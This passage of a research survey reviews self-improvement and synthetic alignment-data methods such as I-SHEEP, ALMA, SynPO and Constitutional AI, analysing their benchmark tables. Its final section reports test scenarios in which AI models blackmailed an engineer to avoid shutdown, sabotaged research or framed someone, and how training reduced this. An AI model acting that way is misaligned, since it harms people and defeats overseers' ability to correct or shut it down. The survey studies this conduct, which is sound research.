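| Model | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench, overall | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded single pass | 5.3 | 7.82 | – | – | 71.3 |
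| Round 1 | 6.6 | 6.43 | 7.76 | 5.11 | 60.8 |
| Round 2 | 9.1 | 7.90 | 8.23 | 7.57 | 61.6 |
| Round 3 | 10.5 | 7.97 | 8.34 | 7.60 | 62.0 |
| Round 4 | 11.2 | 5.45 | 7.43 | 3.48 | 70.4 |
| Round 5 | 11.8 | 5.62 | 7.49 | 3.76 | 70.1 |
| Round 6 | 11.6 | 5.75 | 7.74 | 3.73 | 70.0 |

Liang and colleagues report improvements over round one of up to 78.2% on AlpacaEval and 24.0% on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval gain is 5.2 percentage points, and longer answers may account for some of it, since the paper doesn't report answer lengths. The MT-Bench gain is large in large part because the first-round model scored poorly. The best later model beat the ungraded single pass by only 0.15 points, and the last three models did much worse than the single pass.

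The fall in MT-Bench comes mostly from the second turn, where the user asks a follow-up question. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because the generated data contains only single-turn exchanges, but something else must have changed in round four. The data for rounds two and three was also single-turn, and second-turn scores rose in round two and held in round three. Restarting also prevents the effect of single-turn training from building up in the weights.

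The TriviaQA scores also jumped by more than 8 points in the same round. The researchers ran three rounds with each of five other filters, and all of those models scored between 69.9% and 71.5%, so the unusual scores are the main run's first three, all near 61%. A change in how the researchers trained or tested the model after round three might explain both jumps, but they don't mention one.

The paper credits I-SHEEP with a 12-point rise in TriviaQA over the base model, but a single pass without grading raised the score slightly more. The 72B base model had also scored lower than the 32B one, so it had probably learned many answers that it wasn't giving in the expected form. Producing them in that form didn't require grading or repeated rounds.

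### Restarting or continuing

Liang and colleagues compared three ways of using each round's data, all with the 72B model. They also had the base model generate 20,000 or 30,000 pairs in a single pass, to check whether the loop's gains came only from having more data.

| Training | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, the same for all | 6.6 | 6.43 | 35.7 |
| Restart on newest data, round 2 | 9.1 | 7.90 | 37.3 |
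| Restart on newest data, round 3 | 10.5 | 7.97 | 41.2 |
| Continue from last model, round 2 | 7.8 | 7.76 | 38.5 |
| Continue from last model, round 3 | 8.5 | 7.82 | 38.6 |
| Restart on all data, round 2 | 7.3 | 7.94 | 39.0 |
| Restart on all data, round 3 | 7.5 | 7.94 | 37.5 |
| Single pass, 20,000 pairs | 7.2 | 7.87 | 39.4 |
| Single pass, 30,000 pairs | 6.5 | 7.75 | 38.1 |

Round two gives the cleanest comparison between restarting and continuing, because the same first-round model supplied the data for both and only the starting weights differ. The restarted model did better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on MT-Bench, but followed the instructions on six fewer IFEval prompts. By round three it was ahead on all three tests. By then, though, the two models' training data came from different second-round models, so the larger lead doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

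Restarting training on all the data tests whether older pairs are worth keeping. In round three, this scored 7.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 10.5% for training on the newest data alone. Keeping older data is a common protection against model collapse, but in that setting humans usually wrote the older data. Here it came from earlier models that gave worse answers, so it may have diluted the better examples.

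ISARA left open whether a trained model writes better data than the base model, and the single-pass runs help answer this. The AlpacaEval results suggest it does, since none of the amounts of base-model data tested came close to 10.5%. The other tests are less clear. A single pass with 20,000 pairs beat all three second-round models on IFEval and came within ten prompts of the best third-round model.

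The published training command uses at most 3,000 examples. If that limit applied to every run, the single-pass models trained on no more data than the others, and the comparison would show roughly how much results vary with the choice of examples, not the effect of quantity. The model with 20,000 pairs beat the first-round model by 3.7 points on IFEval and 1.4 on MT-Bench, differences as large as many of the gains between rounds.

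We can't tell from these experiments which approach best preserves knowledge, because the paper's appendix lists identical programming, TriviaQA and reading scores for all three approaches in every round, and the same scores for the single-pass runs. This is probably a copying error.

### Errors that the grader doesn't recognise

Liang and colleagues tested what the grading contributed by running three rounds with different parts of it removed. These are the 72B model's IFEval scores from those runs, which used a simpler grading prompt than the main run.

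| What the model graded | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.7 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Quality of the answer | 37.3 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Following the instruction | 35.5 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| Both | 35.3 | 36.2 | 42.1 |

Without grading, the score rose by ten prompts over three rounds but fell when measured by IFEval's more lenient scoring rule, so repetition alone did little. Grading for quality left the final score almost unchanged, while grading for both quality and instruction-following put the model 25 prompts ahead. A filter that discarded answers with high perplexity made the results worse, with scores of 36.6%, 36.0% and 33.3%. The grader was evidently good at detecting answers that did not follow their instructions, which IFEval also measures.

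False statements are a harder test. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are correct, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of the correct answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If half of a model's answers about stale bread are correct, and it accepts 90% of the correct answers but only 60% of the wrong ones, then 60% of the training data will be correct. If it rates its wrong answers as highly as its correct ones and accepts 90% of both, only 50% will be correct. A stricter threshold doesn't help unless it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

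Song and colleagues use the term "generation-verification gap" for the improvement from filtering. On factual questions, they found a gap below 1 percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size from 0.5B to 72B. When they asked models to grade their own mathematics answers out of 10, the most common grade was 10. I-SHEEP's results on TriviaQA are consistent with the small gap on factual questions. With the simple grading prompt, the 72B model scored 71.4%, 71.2% and 70.4% over three rounds, compared with 71.3% for the ungraded single pass.

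Such an error got through in one of the published pairs, where the task was to explain the grammar of "An ancient vase stands on a brown table". The answer restates the task, adds made-up guidelines, and wrongly calls "on a brown table" the object of the verb. The model gave it 10 for both quality and following the instruction.

Davidson and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because their models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and commercial models showed the same gap. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it judged its own answers that well, the formula implies that filtering would raise their accuracy from 50% to about 87%. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject.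 In their test on music charts, models rejected random top-ten songs more reliably than songs that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

Comparisons between models' answers support the same conclusion. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models that are better at a task are also better at judging it. But Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 86% of the time when it had answered a mathematics problem wrongly and another model had answered it correctly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answers when they were wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this problem, but I-SHEEP's grading prompts ask for the score first and the explanation afterwards.

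Most of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may come from being unable to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies with an added control, replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The judges often chose that answer too, which accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some real bias remained, especially in larger models. On AlpacaEval prompts, it was absent in Qwen2.5 models up to 3B, but was 4.9 percentage points at 7B and 11.9 at 32B. A different grader of similar ability would therefore miss many of the same errors in a loop like I-SHEEP.

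Asking for the grade in a separate prompt may still help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the errors come from an outside source. I-SHEEP shows the model its answer as a text to assess, which may avoid some of this blind spot but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

Grading also changes which prompts the next model is trained on. I-SHEEP generates one answer per prompt, so rejecting an answer also removes its prompt. If a model often fails at one kind of task and gives those answers low grades, few examples of that task remain to train the next model. Sampling several answers per prompt would make it more likely that at least one is good enough to keep.

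## ALMA and SynPO: selected answers and preference pairs over several rounds

ALMA (Alignment with Minimal Annotation) generates 200 answers to each prompt, compared with I-SHEEP's one, and keeps the best, as chosen by a judge trained on human ratings. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) report that their model kept improving for ten rounds. SynPO (2025) also trains on rejected answers, as examples of what to avoid.

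### The ALMA loop

Yasunaga and colleagues, at Meta, started with the base model Llama 3 8B ($M_0$) and 5,000 prompt-and-answer pairs from an open dataset. They fine-tuned $M_0$ on these pairs twice, in runs that differed only by chance, to get two initial checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Each later round has four steps.

1. The algorithm picks 50,000 new prompts from a stock of 100 million. $M_0$ wrote the stock in advance, seeing three to five seed prompts each time.
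2. The two initial checkpoints and the newest model each write a third of the 200 answers to every prompt.
3. The judge scores all the answers, and the algorithm keeps the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tuning restarts from $M_0$, using the 5,000 seeds and the selected answers from every round so far.

The stock of prompts contained many everyday requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, and few long or specialised ones. To correct this, the researchers grouped them into a million clusters using $M_0$'s internal representations. In each round, they took one unused prompt from each of 50,000 clusters, so a large cluster of travel questions counted no more than a small cluster of medical ones.

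Over ten rounds the models wrote 100 million answers. The final model trained on 500,000 of them.

### The judge

The judge is also a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. It was trained on 4,000 ratings from annotators, who scored two answers to each of 2,000 prompts from 0 ("unusable") to 10 ("outstanding"). With the seed pairs, that makes 9,000 labelled examples. By comparison, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant built on the same base model, was trained on millions of human annotations.

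A judge that gives whole-number scores will often give several of the 200 answers a 9. ALMA therefore uses the probability $P(i)$ that the judge assigns to each possible score:

$$s = \sum_{i=0}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

An answer scores 8.6 if the judge puts 60% probability on a score of 9 and 40% on 8, and 9.2 if it puts 80% on 9 and 20% on 10. Finally, the judge scores 20,000 generated answers and trains on its own scores.

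The table shows how often each version preferred the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test of judges.

| Judge | All comparisons (%) | Hard chat comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples | 49.2 | 37.2 |
| Fine-tuned, whole-number scores | 66.9 | 35.7 |
| Fine-tuned, averaged scores | 84.6 | 55.0 |
| Also trained on its own scores | 86.3 | 53.7 |

Fine-tuning and averaging each added 17.7 points across all comparisons. Averaging probably helped in part by breaking ties. Training the judge on its own scores helped only with reasoning. On the hard chat comparisons, the final judge did little better than chance, so it may often choose wrongly among 200 answers of similar quality.

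### Scores over eleven rounds

Yasunaga and colleagues count the initial fine-tuning as round 1, so their final model comes from round 11. They used two graders, GPT-4o and the open reward model Armo, and averaged scores over five sets of test prompts.

| Model | Armo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples | 3.95 | 4.00 |
| Round 1 (seeds only) | 7.78 | 7.94 |
| Round 2 | 7.89 | – |
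| Round 3 | 7.99 | – |
| Round 4 | 8.07 | – |
| Round 5 | 8.15 | – |
| Round 6 | 8.20 | – |
| Round 11 | 8.34 | 8.22 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.41 | 8.25 |

Most of the improvement came from the seeds, before the loop began. The ten rounds that followed closed about 90% of the remaining gap to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gain per round fell from 0.11 points in the first to an average of 0.03 in the last five.

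The gain from the loop was twice as large on Armo (0.56) as on GPT-4o (0.28), and so was the lead of Llama 3 8B Instruct over the round 1 model. The larger gain on Armo therefore probably comes from a difference in the graders' scales, rather than from the researchers' use of Armo to make their design choices, which could have inflated the Armo scores.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, ALMA's length-controlled win rate was 22.8% and Llama 3 8B Instruct's was 22.9%. The paper does not report this figure for the round 1 model, so it is unknown how much the loop contributed to the result. The tests mostly measured helpfulness and accuracy, and the researchers left a closer study of safety to future work.

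### Why ALMA kept improving

Yasunaga and colleagues attribute the gains over many rounds to mixing checkpoints, using new prompts in every round, and restarting from the base model. They didn't test the last two separately.

The choice of checkpoints made little difference in their test, which covered only round 3. MT-Bench scores were 7.55 with all three checkpoints, 7.53 with only the newest model and 7.51 with only the initial two. The researchers also report more invented facts when only the newest model wrote the answers, but their evidence is a drop from 8.32 to 8.26 on science questions, which is tiny for a category with about ten questions. Invented facts could still build up over ten rounds.

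If the initial checkpoints' answers were almost as useful as the newest model's, much of the improvement may have come from adding another 50,000 well-chosen answers each round. Having the initial checkpoints answer all 500,000 prompts in a single round would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

Choosing prompts from different clusters had a clearer effect. With 50,000 prompts chosen at random, the Armo average rose only from the round 1 model's 7.78 to 7.79, and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.36 to 7.23. With prompts from different clusters, the scores were 7.89 and 7.47. This comparison appears, from its scores, to come from round 2, where clustering accounted for nearly all of the gain.

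The evidence on the number of answers is harder to interpret. The best answer kept improving beyond the 10 to 20 samples typical of earlier work, and was still improving at 200. The researchers then varied the number of answers and rounds while keeping total computation fixed.

| Answers per prompt | Rounds after the first | Final Armo score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 8.17 |
| 200 | 10 | 8.34 |
| 133 | 15 | 8.13 |

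The run with 400 answers scored no higher than the main run had after five such rounds (8.20). The longest run scored even lower, despite training on the most data. Perhaps 133 answers are too few, or perhaps the run peaked and then declined, as *Step-On-Feet Tuning* did. The paper gives only that run's final score.

Results did decline in a simpler loop of the same kind. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt, graded them itself and trained on the best. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.0% and 9.6% in the first two rounds, then fell to 8.8% and 6.6% in the next two. ALMA had a separate judge, many more answers and ten times as many prompts per round, so several differences could explain its better result. The judge is a good candidate, because Wang and colleagues' main methods improved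 considerably when a stronger outside judge replaced the model's own grades.

Other research also supports restarting. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter model over four rounds to score well with a small reward model, using a larger reward model in place of human opinion. Restarting each round from the initial fine-tuned model was the most reliable approach. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit the small reward model. However, Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model with new labels every round, whereas ALMA's judge stayed fixed.

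### SynPO: learning from better and worse answers

Preference training gives a model two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses seed examples to produce preference pairs. Its method, SynPO, started with versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that had already been fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations. The seeds were 18,000 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

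Before the first round, the researchers train a copy of the model to write prompts from keywords. They give it two keywords from each seed prompt and an irrelevant one from another prompt, and train it to reproduce the seed prompt. The irrelevant keyword teaches it to ignore words that don't fit. After training, it can turn any three words from a web page into a new prompt. Each round $t$ then goes as follows.

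1. The current model $M_{t-1}$ answers the seed prompts. A fresh copy of the initial model $M_0$ learns to rewrite these answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. Dong and colleagues call this copy the response improver.
2. $M_{t-1}$ answers about 50,000 new prompts, and the improver rewrites its answers. The rewritten answers are the chosen ones, and $M_0$'s own answers to the same prompts are the rejected ones.
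3. A small scoring model keeps only pairs in which the chosen answer is clearly better. Another rule removes very repetitive text.
4. The algorithm adds 10,000 of these pairs to those from earlier rounds and trains $M_0$ on the whole set to produce $M_t$.

Suppose $M_0$ answers that the fridge makes bread stale by drying it out. The improver was trained on thousands of GPT-4 Turbo's corrections, so it might rewrite a later model's answer to mention starch. Training then favours the starch answer over the drying one. But GPT-4 Turbo doesn't correct answers to the new prompts, so the improver can also produce a more polished version of the same mistake.

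The loss comes from an existing method, SimPO. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ in tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one. If the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one, with $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, the bracket equals 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. Raising the chosen answer's average relative to the rejected one's lowers the loss. Dividing by length keeps the comparison from depending simply on how many tokens each answer has.

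### Gains by round

The table shows win rates in percent. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 harder requests, and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for both tests.

| Round | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 (raw) | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 (raw) | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
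| 1 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 28.1 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 31.7 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 31.4 |

AlpacaEval scores rose in every round, but Arena-Hard scores peaked in round 3. On MT-Bench, Llama's scores for follow-up questions also fell in round 4, from 7.34 to 7.04. These drops are small and could be due to chance.

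Much of SynPO's improvement came from GPT-4 Turbo's answers rather than from the model improving itself. Fine-tuning Llama on the 18,000 seeds raised its length-controlled win rate from 5.4% to 20.1%, and preference training on the seeds then raised it to 24.6%. Together, these two steps account for about 70% of SynPO's total gain. The repeated rounds added a substantial 7.5 points. In a comparison without the improver, the same scoring models picked the best and worst of five answers that Llama wrote, and four rounds of this reached only 14.2%.

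SynPO's use of the initial model for rejected answers probably also helps. When both answers come from the newest model, they become harder to tell apart as the model improves. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over the rounds. Taking the rejected answer from the initial model whenever its worst answer scored lower raised the final length-controlled win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%.

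Dong and colleagues also report average gains of 5.0 points for Llama and 3.2 for Mistral on six tests that don't use a GPT-4 judge. TruthfulQA, one of the six, accounted for 61% of Llama's gain and 82% of Mistral's. The seeds came from a collection that includes TruthfulQA questions. The researchers checked for leaks by searching for shared runs of 13 words and found only one affected question. But most TruthfulQA questions are shorter than 13 words, so the search could have missed exact copies.

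### Costs and the judge's tastes

ALMA and SynPO both need far more seeds than ISARA's 64. ALMA also used 512 H100 processors for about five days, or roughly 61,000 processor-hours. Yasunaga and colleagues accept this heavy use of compute in exchange for needing fewer human labels, and point out that the finished model takes no extra compute to run.

Training can also teach a model to match its judge's preferences. ALMA instructs its judge to consider depth and "level of detail", and SynPO instructs its improver to provide "comprehensive detail", so both could reward longer answers. In SynPO, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the seed answers, judged the results and supplied AlpacaEval's comparison answers, so a model could score better by learning GPT-4 Turbo's style. Controlling for length would not remove that advantage.

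Neither paper reports answer lengths. SynPO doesn't discuss length directly, but its results suggest that answers grew longer. Mistral's raw win rate was below its length-controlled rate at the start (3.6% against 6.6%) and above it after four rounds (36.4% against 34.0%). Length apparently lowered the raw win rate at first and raised it slightly by the end, but most of the gain remained after correcting for length. ALMA's only evidence on length is its length-controlled result, which shows that longer answers alone don't explain its near-tie with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

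Related systems show the effect more clearly. ALMA builds on Self-Rewarding, a method in which the model judges its own answers. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter Self-Rewarding model rose from 9.9% to 20.4% between the first and third rounds, while its answers became 2.3 times as long. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew much longer in the last rounds and its length-controlled win rate fell.

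The judge may not be the only cause. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ranked two sets of answers with PairRM, which SynPO also used for Mistral. A model trained on its own answers wrote 2,198 characters on average, compared with 1,623 for one trained on other models' answers. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model's own chosen and rejected answers were too similar, so training exaggerated small differences. Wang and colleagues argue instead that similar pairs produce almost no training signal. SynPO should suffer less from either problem because its chosen and rejected answers come from different models.

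A weak judge may also have hurt Mistral's mathematics scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral went from 34.7% to 36.4%, 27.4%, 25.3% and 31.1% over four rounds of SynPO, while Llama rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues blame PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, for letting through wrong answers that Llama's larger scoring model would have removed. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison without the improver also used PairRM, and Mistral reached 36.9% in its best round. The improver's rewriting may have made wrong solutions look more convincing.

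ALMA has some protection against exploiting its judge. Choosing the best of $n$ answers shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 4.3 for 200 answers. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, quality collapsed only beyond a divergence of about 200. The shift could build up over ten rounds, but two-thirds of ALMA's answers always come from the initial checkpoints.

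A developer can also correct for length before training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen et al., 2025) adjusts the scores so that the chosen answers aren't systematically longer, and mixes in earlier data. It reports gains of more than 8 points in length-controlled win rate for every model tested.

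## Alignment data written under a constitution: Llama 3-8B and Claude

ALMA used human ratings to learn what makes a good answer, and SynPO used GPT-4 Turbo's writing. In Constitutional AI, people write the standard as a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model rewrites its own answers to meet it.

### Critique and revision

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) started with models that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a model was asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an app. When asked to identify anything harmful in its answer, it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. It was then told to rewrite the answer, and it advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.

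The researchers had the model criticise and revise each answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Next, the fine-tuned model answered each prompt twice, and a model chose the less harmful answer according to a principle. The researchers used these choices and human ratings of helpfulness to train the model further by reinforcement learning.

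The model's weights stay the same during the four revisions, so these are not rounds of the bootstrapping loop, but the text can still drift. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The fourth critique is that talk of the law may be too intense for young children, although nobody has mentioned a child, and the last revision no longer says that theft is illegal. Across the test prompts, harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues read samples and judged that the first revision removed most of the harm.

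### A replication on Llama 3-8B

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages on a much smaller model.

1. Zhang fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on a set of instructions with answers from GPT-4, so that it could hold a conversation.
2. This model answered harmful questions, criticised its answers and revised them. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the questions, each paired with its final revision.
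3. The resulting model answered harmful questions twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. Zhang used 5,000 of these pairs for preference training.

The table compares the model after step 1 with the final model. The attacks are harmful requests from a public test set.

| Measure | After step 1 | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
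| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became much safer, though two in five attacks still worked. Zhang suggests that it lost helpfulness by refusing toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks, so justified refusals can't explain much of the drop. Most of the drop came in the second turn. One likely cause is that the final model, as Zhang found, sometimes kept repeating its goodbyes ("Have a great day! :)"). A first answer that ends this way becomes part of the prompt for the follow-up question.

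The choice of preferred answers may also have hurt the results. In Zhang's worked example, a user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer says that crime has serious consequences and that nobody should celebrate robbers. The other is a refusal on the grounds that the question would take "an immense amount of research". GPT-4o preferred the refusal, which is evasive and gives a false reason. Bai and colleagues designed their method partly to eliminate evasive answers, but the principle used in this example had GPT-4o judge only which answer was less harmful.

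### From repeated emojis to repeated goodbyes

Zhang traced the repeated goodbyes to step 2, where many of the revisions contained repeated emojis. According to Zhang, the model overfitted to these and learned to repeat whole sentences. Zhang calls the result model collapse, a term with several conflicting definitions. Error accumulation is a more precise term, because a fault in one model's text became a worse fault in the next model's.

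Step 3 could have spread the fault further. The fine-tuned model wrote both answers in every pair, and GPT-4o judged them for harm, so an answer with a repetitive ending could easily win. ISARA's filter similarly failed to remove the words "End of Conversation".

The explanation is plausible, but Zhang observed only the emojis in the training data and the repeated goodbyes in the final model, not the steps between them. The paper doesn't report how many revisions had the fault, whether the model was already repeating itself before step 3, or what happens when the emojis are removed.

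In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang later tried to prevent the collapse by having GPT-4o-mini delete emojis, repeated sentences and broken endings from the revisions, and then from the answer pairs, without changing whether an answer refused or complied. Training went smoothly, and the model came to favour the chosen answer in 68% of pairs. Zhang concludes that the cleaned pipeline is free of collapse, but had not yet tested the new model's answers for repetition, safety or helpfulness. The smooth training curves are weak evidence for that conclusion because, by Zhang's account, they match the healthy part of the curves from the original run, which produced the model with the repeated goodbyes.

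### Does self-improvement need a large model?

Zhang concludes more broadly from the first experiment that self-improvement is "an emergent property" which small models lack. Zhang thinks the original 52-billion-parameter model avoided the fault because it had more capacity. Results from a single 8-billion-parameter model can't establish either claim. The two projects also used different training methods, and Bai and colleagues put sample critiques and revisions in the model's prompt, which Zhang doesn't mention doing.

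The large model also became repetitive. Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made their models add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to harmful prompts. This repetition is milder than an endless goodbye, but it also spread through training.

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) reports a better result with an even smaller model. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the revisions, and the team trained the base version of Mistral 7B on them together with general conversations. Adding 15% of the revisions raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38. The final model responded safely to all ten harmful test prompts, compared with five for a model trained without the revisions. Ten prompts is a very small test, and the team thinks the MT-Bench gain came partly from the strength of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Before training,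 the team also noticed that some revisions opened with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", a fault much like Zhang's emojis, and added worked examples to the prompt to prevent it.

Models of similar size can also differ widely in how well they revise harmful answers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested critique and revision, without training on the results, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first disabled the models' tendency to refuse. The two Llama-based models made their answers much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested improvements to a harmful answer. The comparison is unfair to Qwen, because disabling refusals also cut its score on a test of moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. Gemma's score fell by only 2 points, so that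 kind of damage doesn't explain its failure.

The evidence for a minimum level of ability is better. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 models judge their own answers to logic puzzles and train on the judgements. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 31.0% to 40.7%. The researchers suggest that a model needs to solve about 30% of the puzzles before training on its own judgements does more good than harm.

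Parameter count is a poor guide to that minimum. Song and colleagues found that Llama 2-7B gained nothing from checking its own mathematics by almost any method, while Llama 3-8B, the model Zhang used, did gain when it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The two are nearly the same size, but the newer model's initial training used far more computation. These tests used puzzles and mathematics problems with definite answers, so the threshold for judging harm could be quite different. Still, Llama 3-8B was evidently good enough to produce revisions that made it safer, and a simple filter could have caught its most visible fault.

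### Anthropic's pipeline for Claude

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. Its main measure averages results from three tests where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

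They first tried training on situations that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote the scenarios and responded to them, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. The filter selected for the right action, but the assistant may have resisted without giving a reason, or without considering the harmful option.

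Next, the researchers added instructions to the prompt when the model wrote its responses. Under the best set, the model had to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They filtered the transcripts as before and removed the instructions before training, a form of context distillation. The rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement didn't come from extra data.

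In one published sample, produced without the added instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system, but only after a long discussion of its own goals. In another, produced with them, an assistant that manages security says that falsifying records would be deceptive and that the measure it is judged by is unfair, and plans to raise the matter through proper channels. This reasoning appears in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning.

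Training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, so Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset on a different subject from the test. In their "difficult advice" data, a user has an ethical problem and the assistant gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the dataset in stages.

1. The model takes a section of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, lists relevant principles, and invents scenarios that would test them.
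2. It drafts a prompt for each scenario.
3. It reviews the prompt and makes it more realistic, for instance by removing an introduction in which the user gives their name.
4. It answers the new prompt under added instructions that include part of the constitution.
5. A new instance of the model reads the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

The added instructions are then removed before training. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to shut off without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. It suggests allowing automatic action where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of an earlier blackout.

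This is a single pass with several stages of editing. $M_0$ generates and revises the data for $M_1$, but $M_1$ does not generate data for a later model. The percentages in the table compare different datasets, not successive rounds.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary answers, filtered (30 million tokens) | 15% |
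| Test-like scenarios, added instructions (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, added instructions (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, all stages (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the prompt review | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The prompt review made no clear difference, since 2% is within the margin of error. The final rewrite accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Without it, the advice data was hardly better than no extra training, even though the model had written those answers with part of the constitution in its prompt. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could merge the last two stages. They don't report a version in which the second instance rewrites the answers without seeing the constitution, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the constitution and how much from writing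 a second draft.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) adapts the method to an open model, gpt-oss-20b, which answers questions with the constitution in its prompt and then trains without it. This version replaces the rewriting stage with a filter that checks the answers and the reasoning for consistency with the constitution.

### Why 3 million tokens matched 85 million

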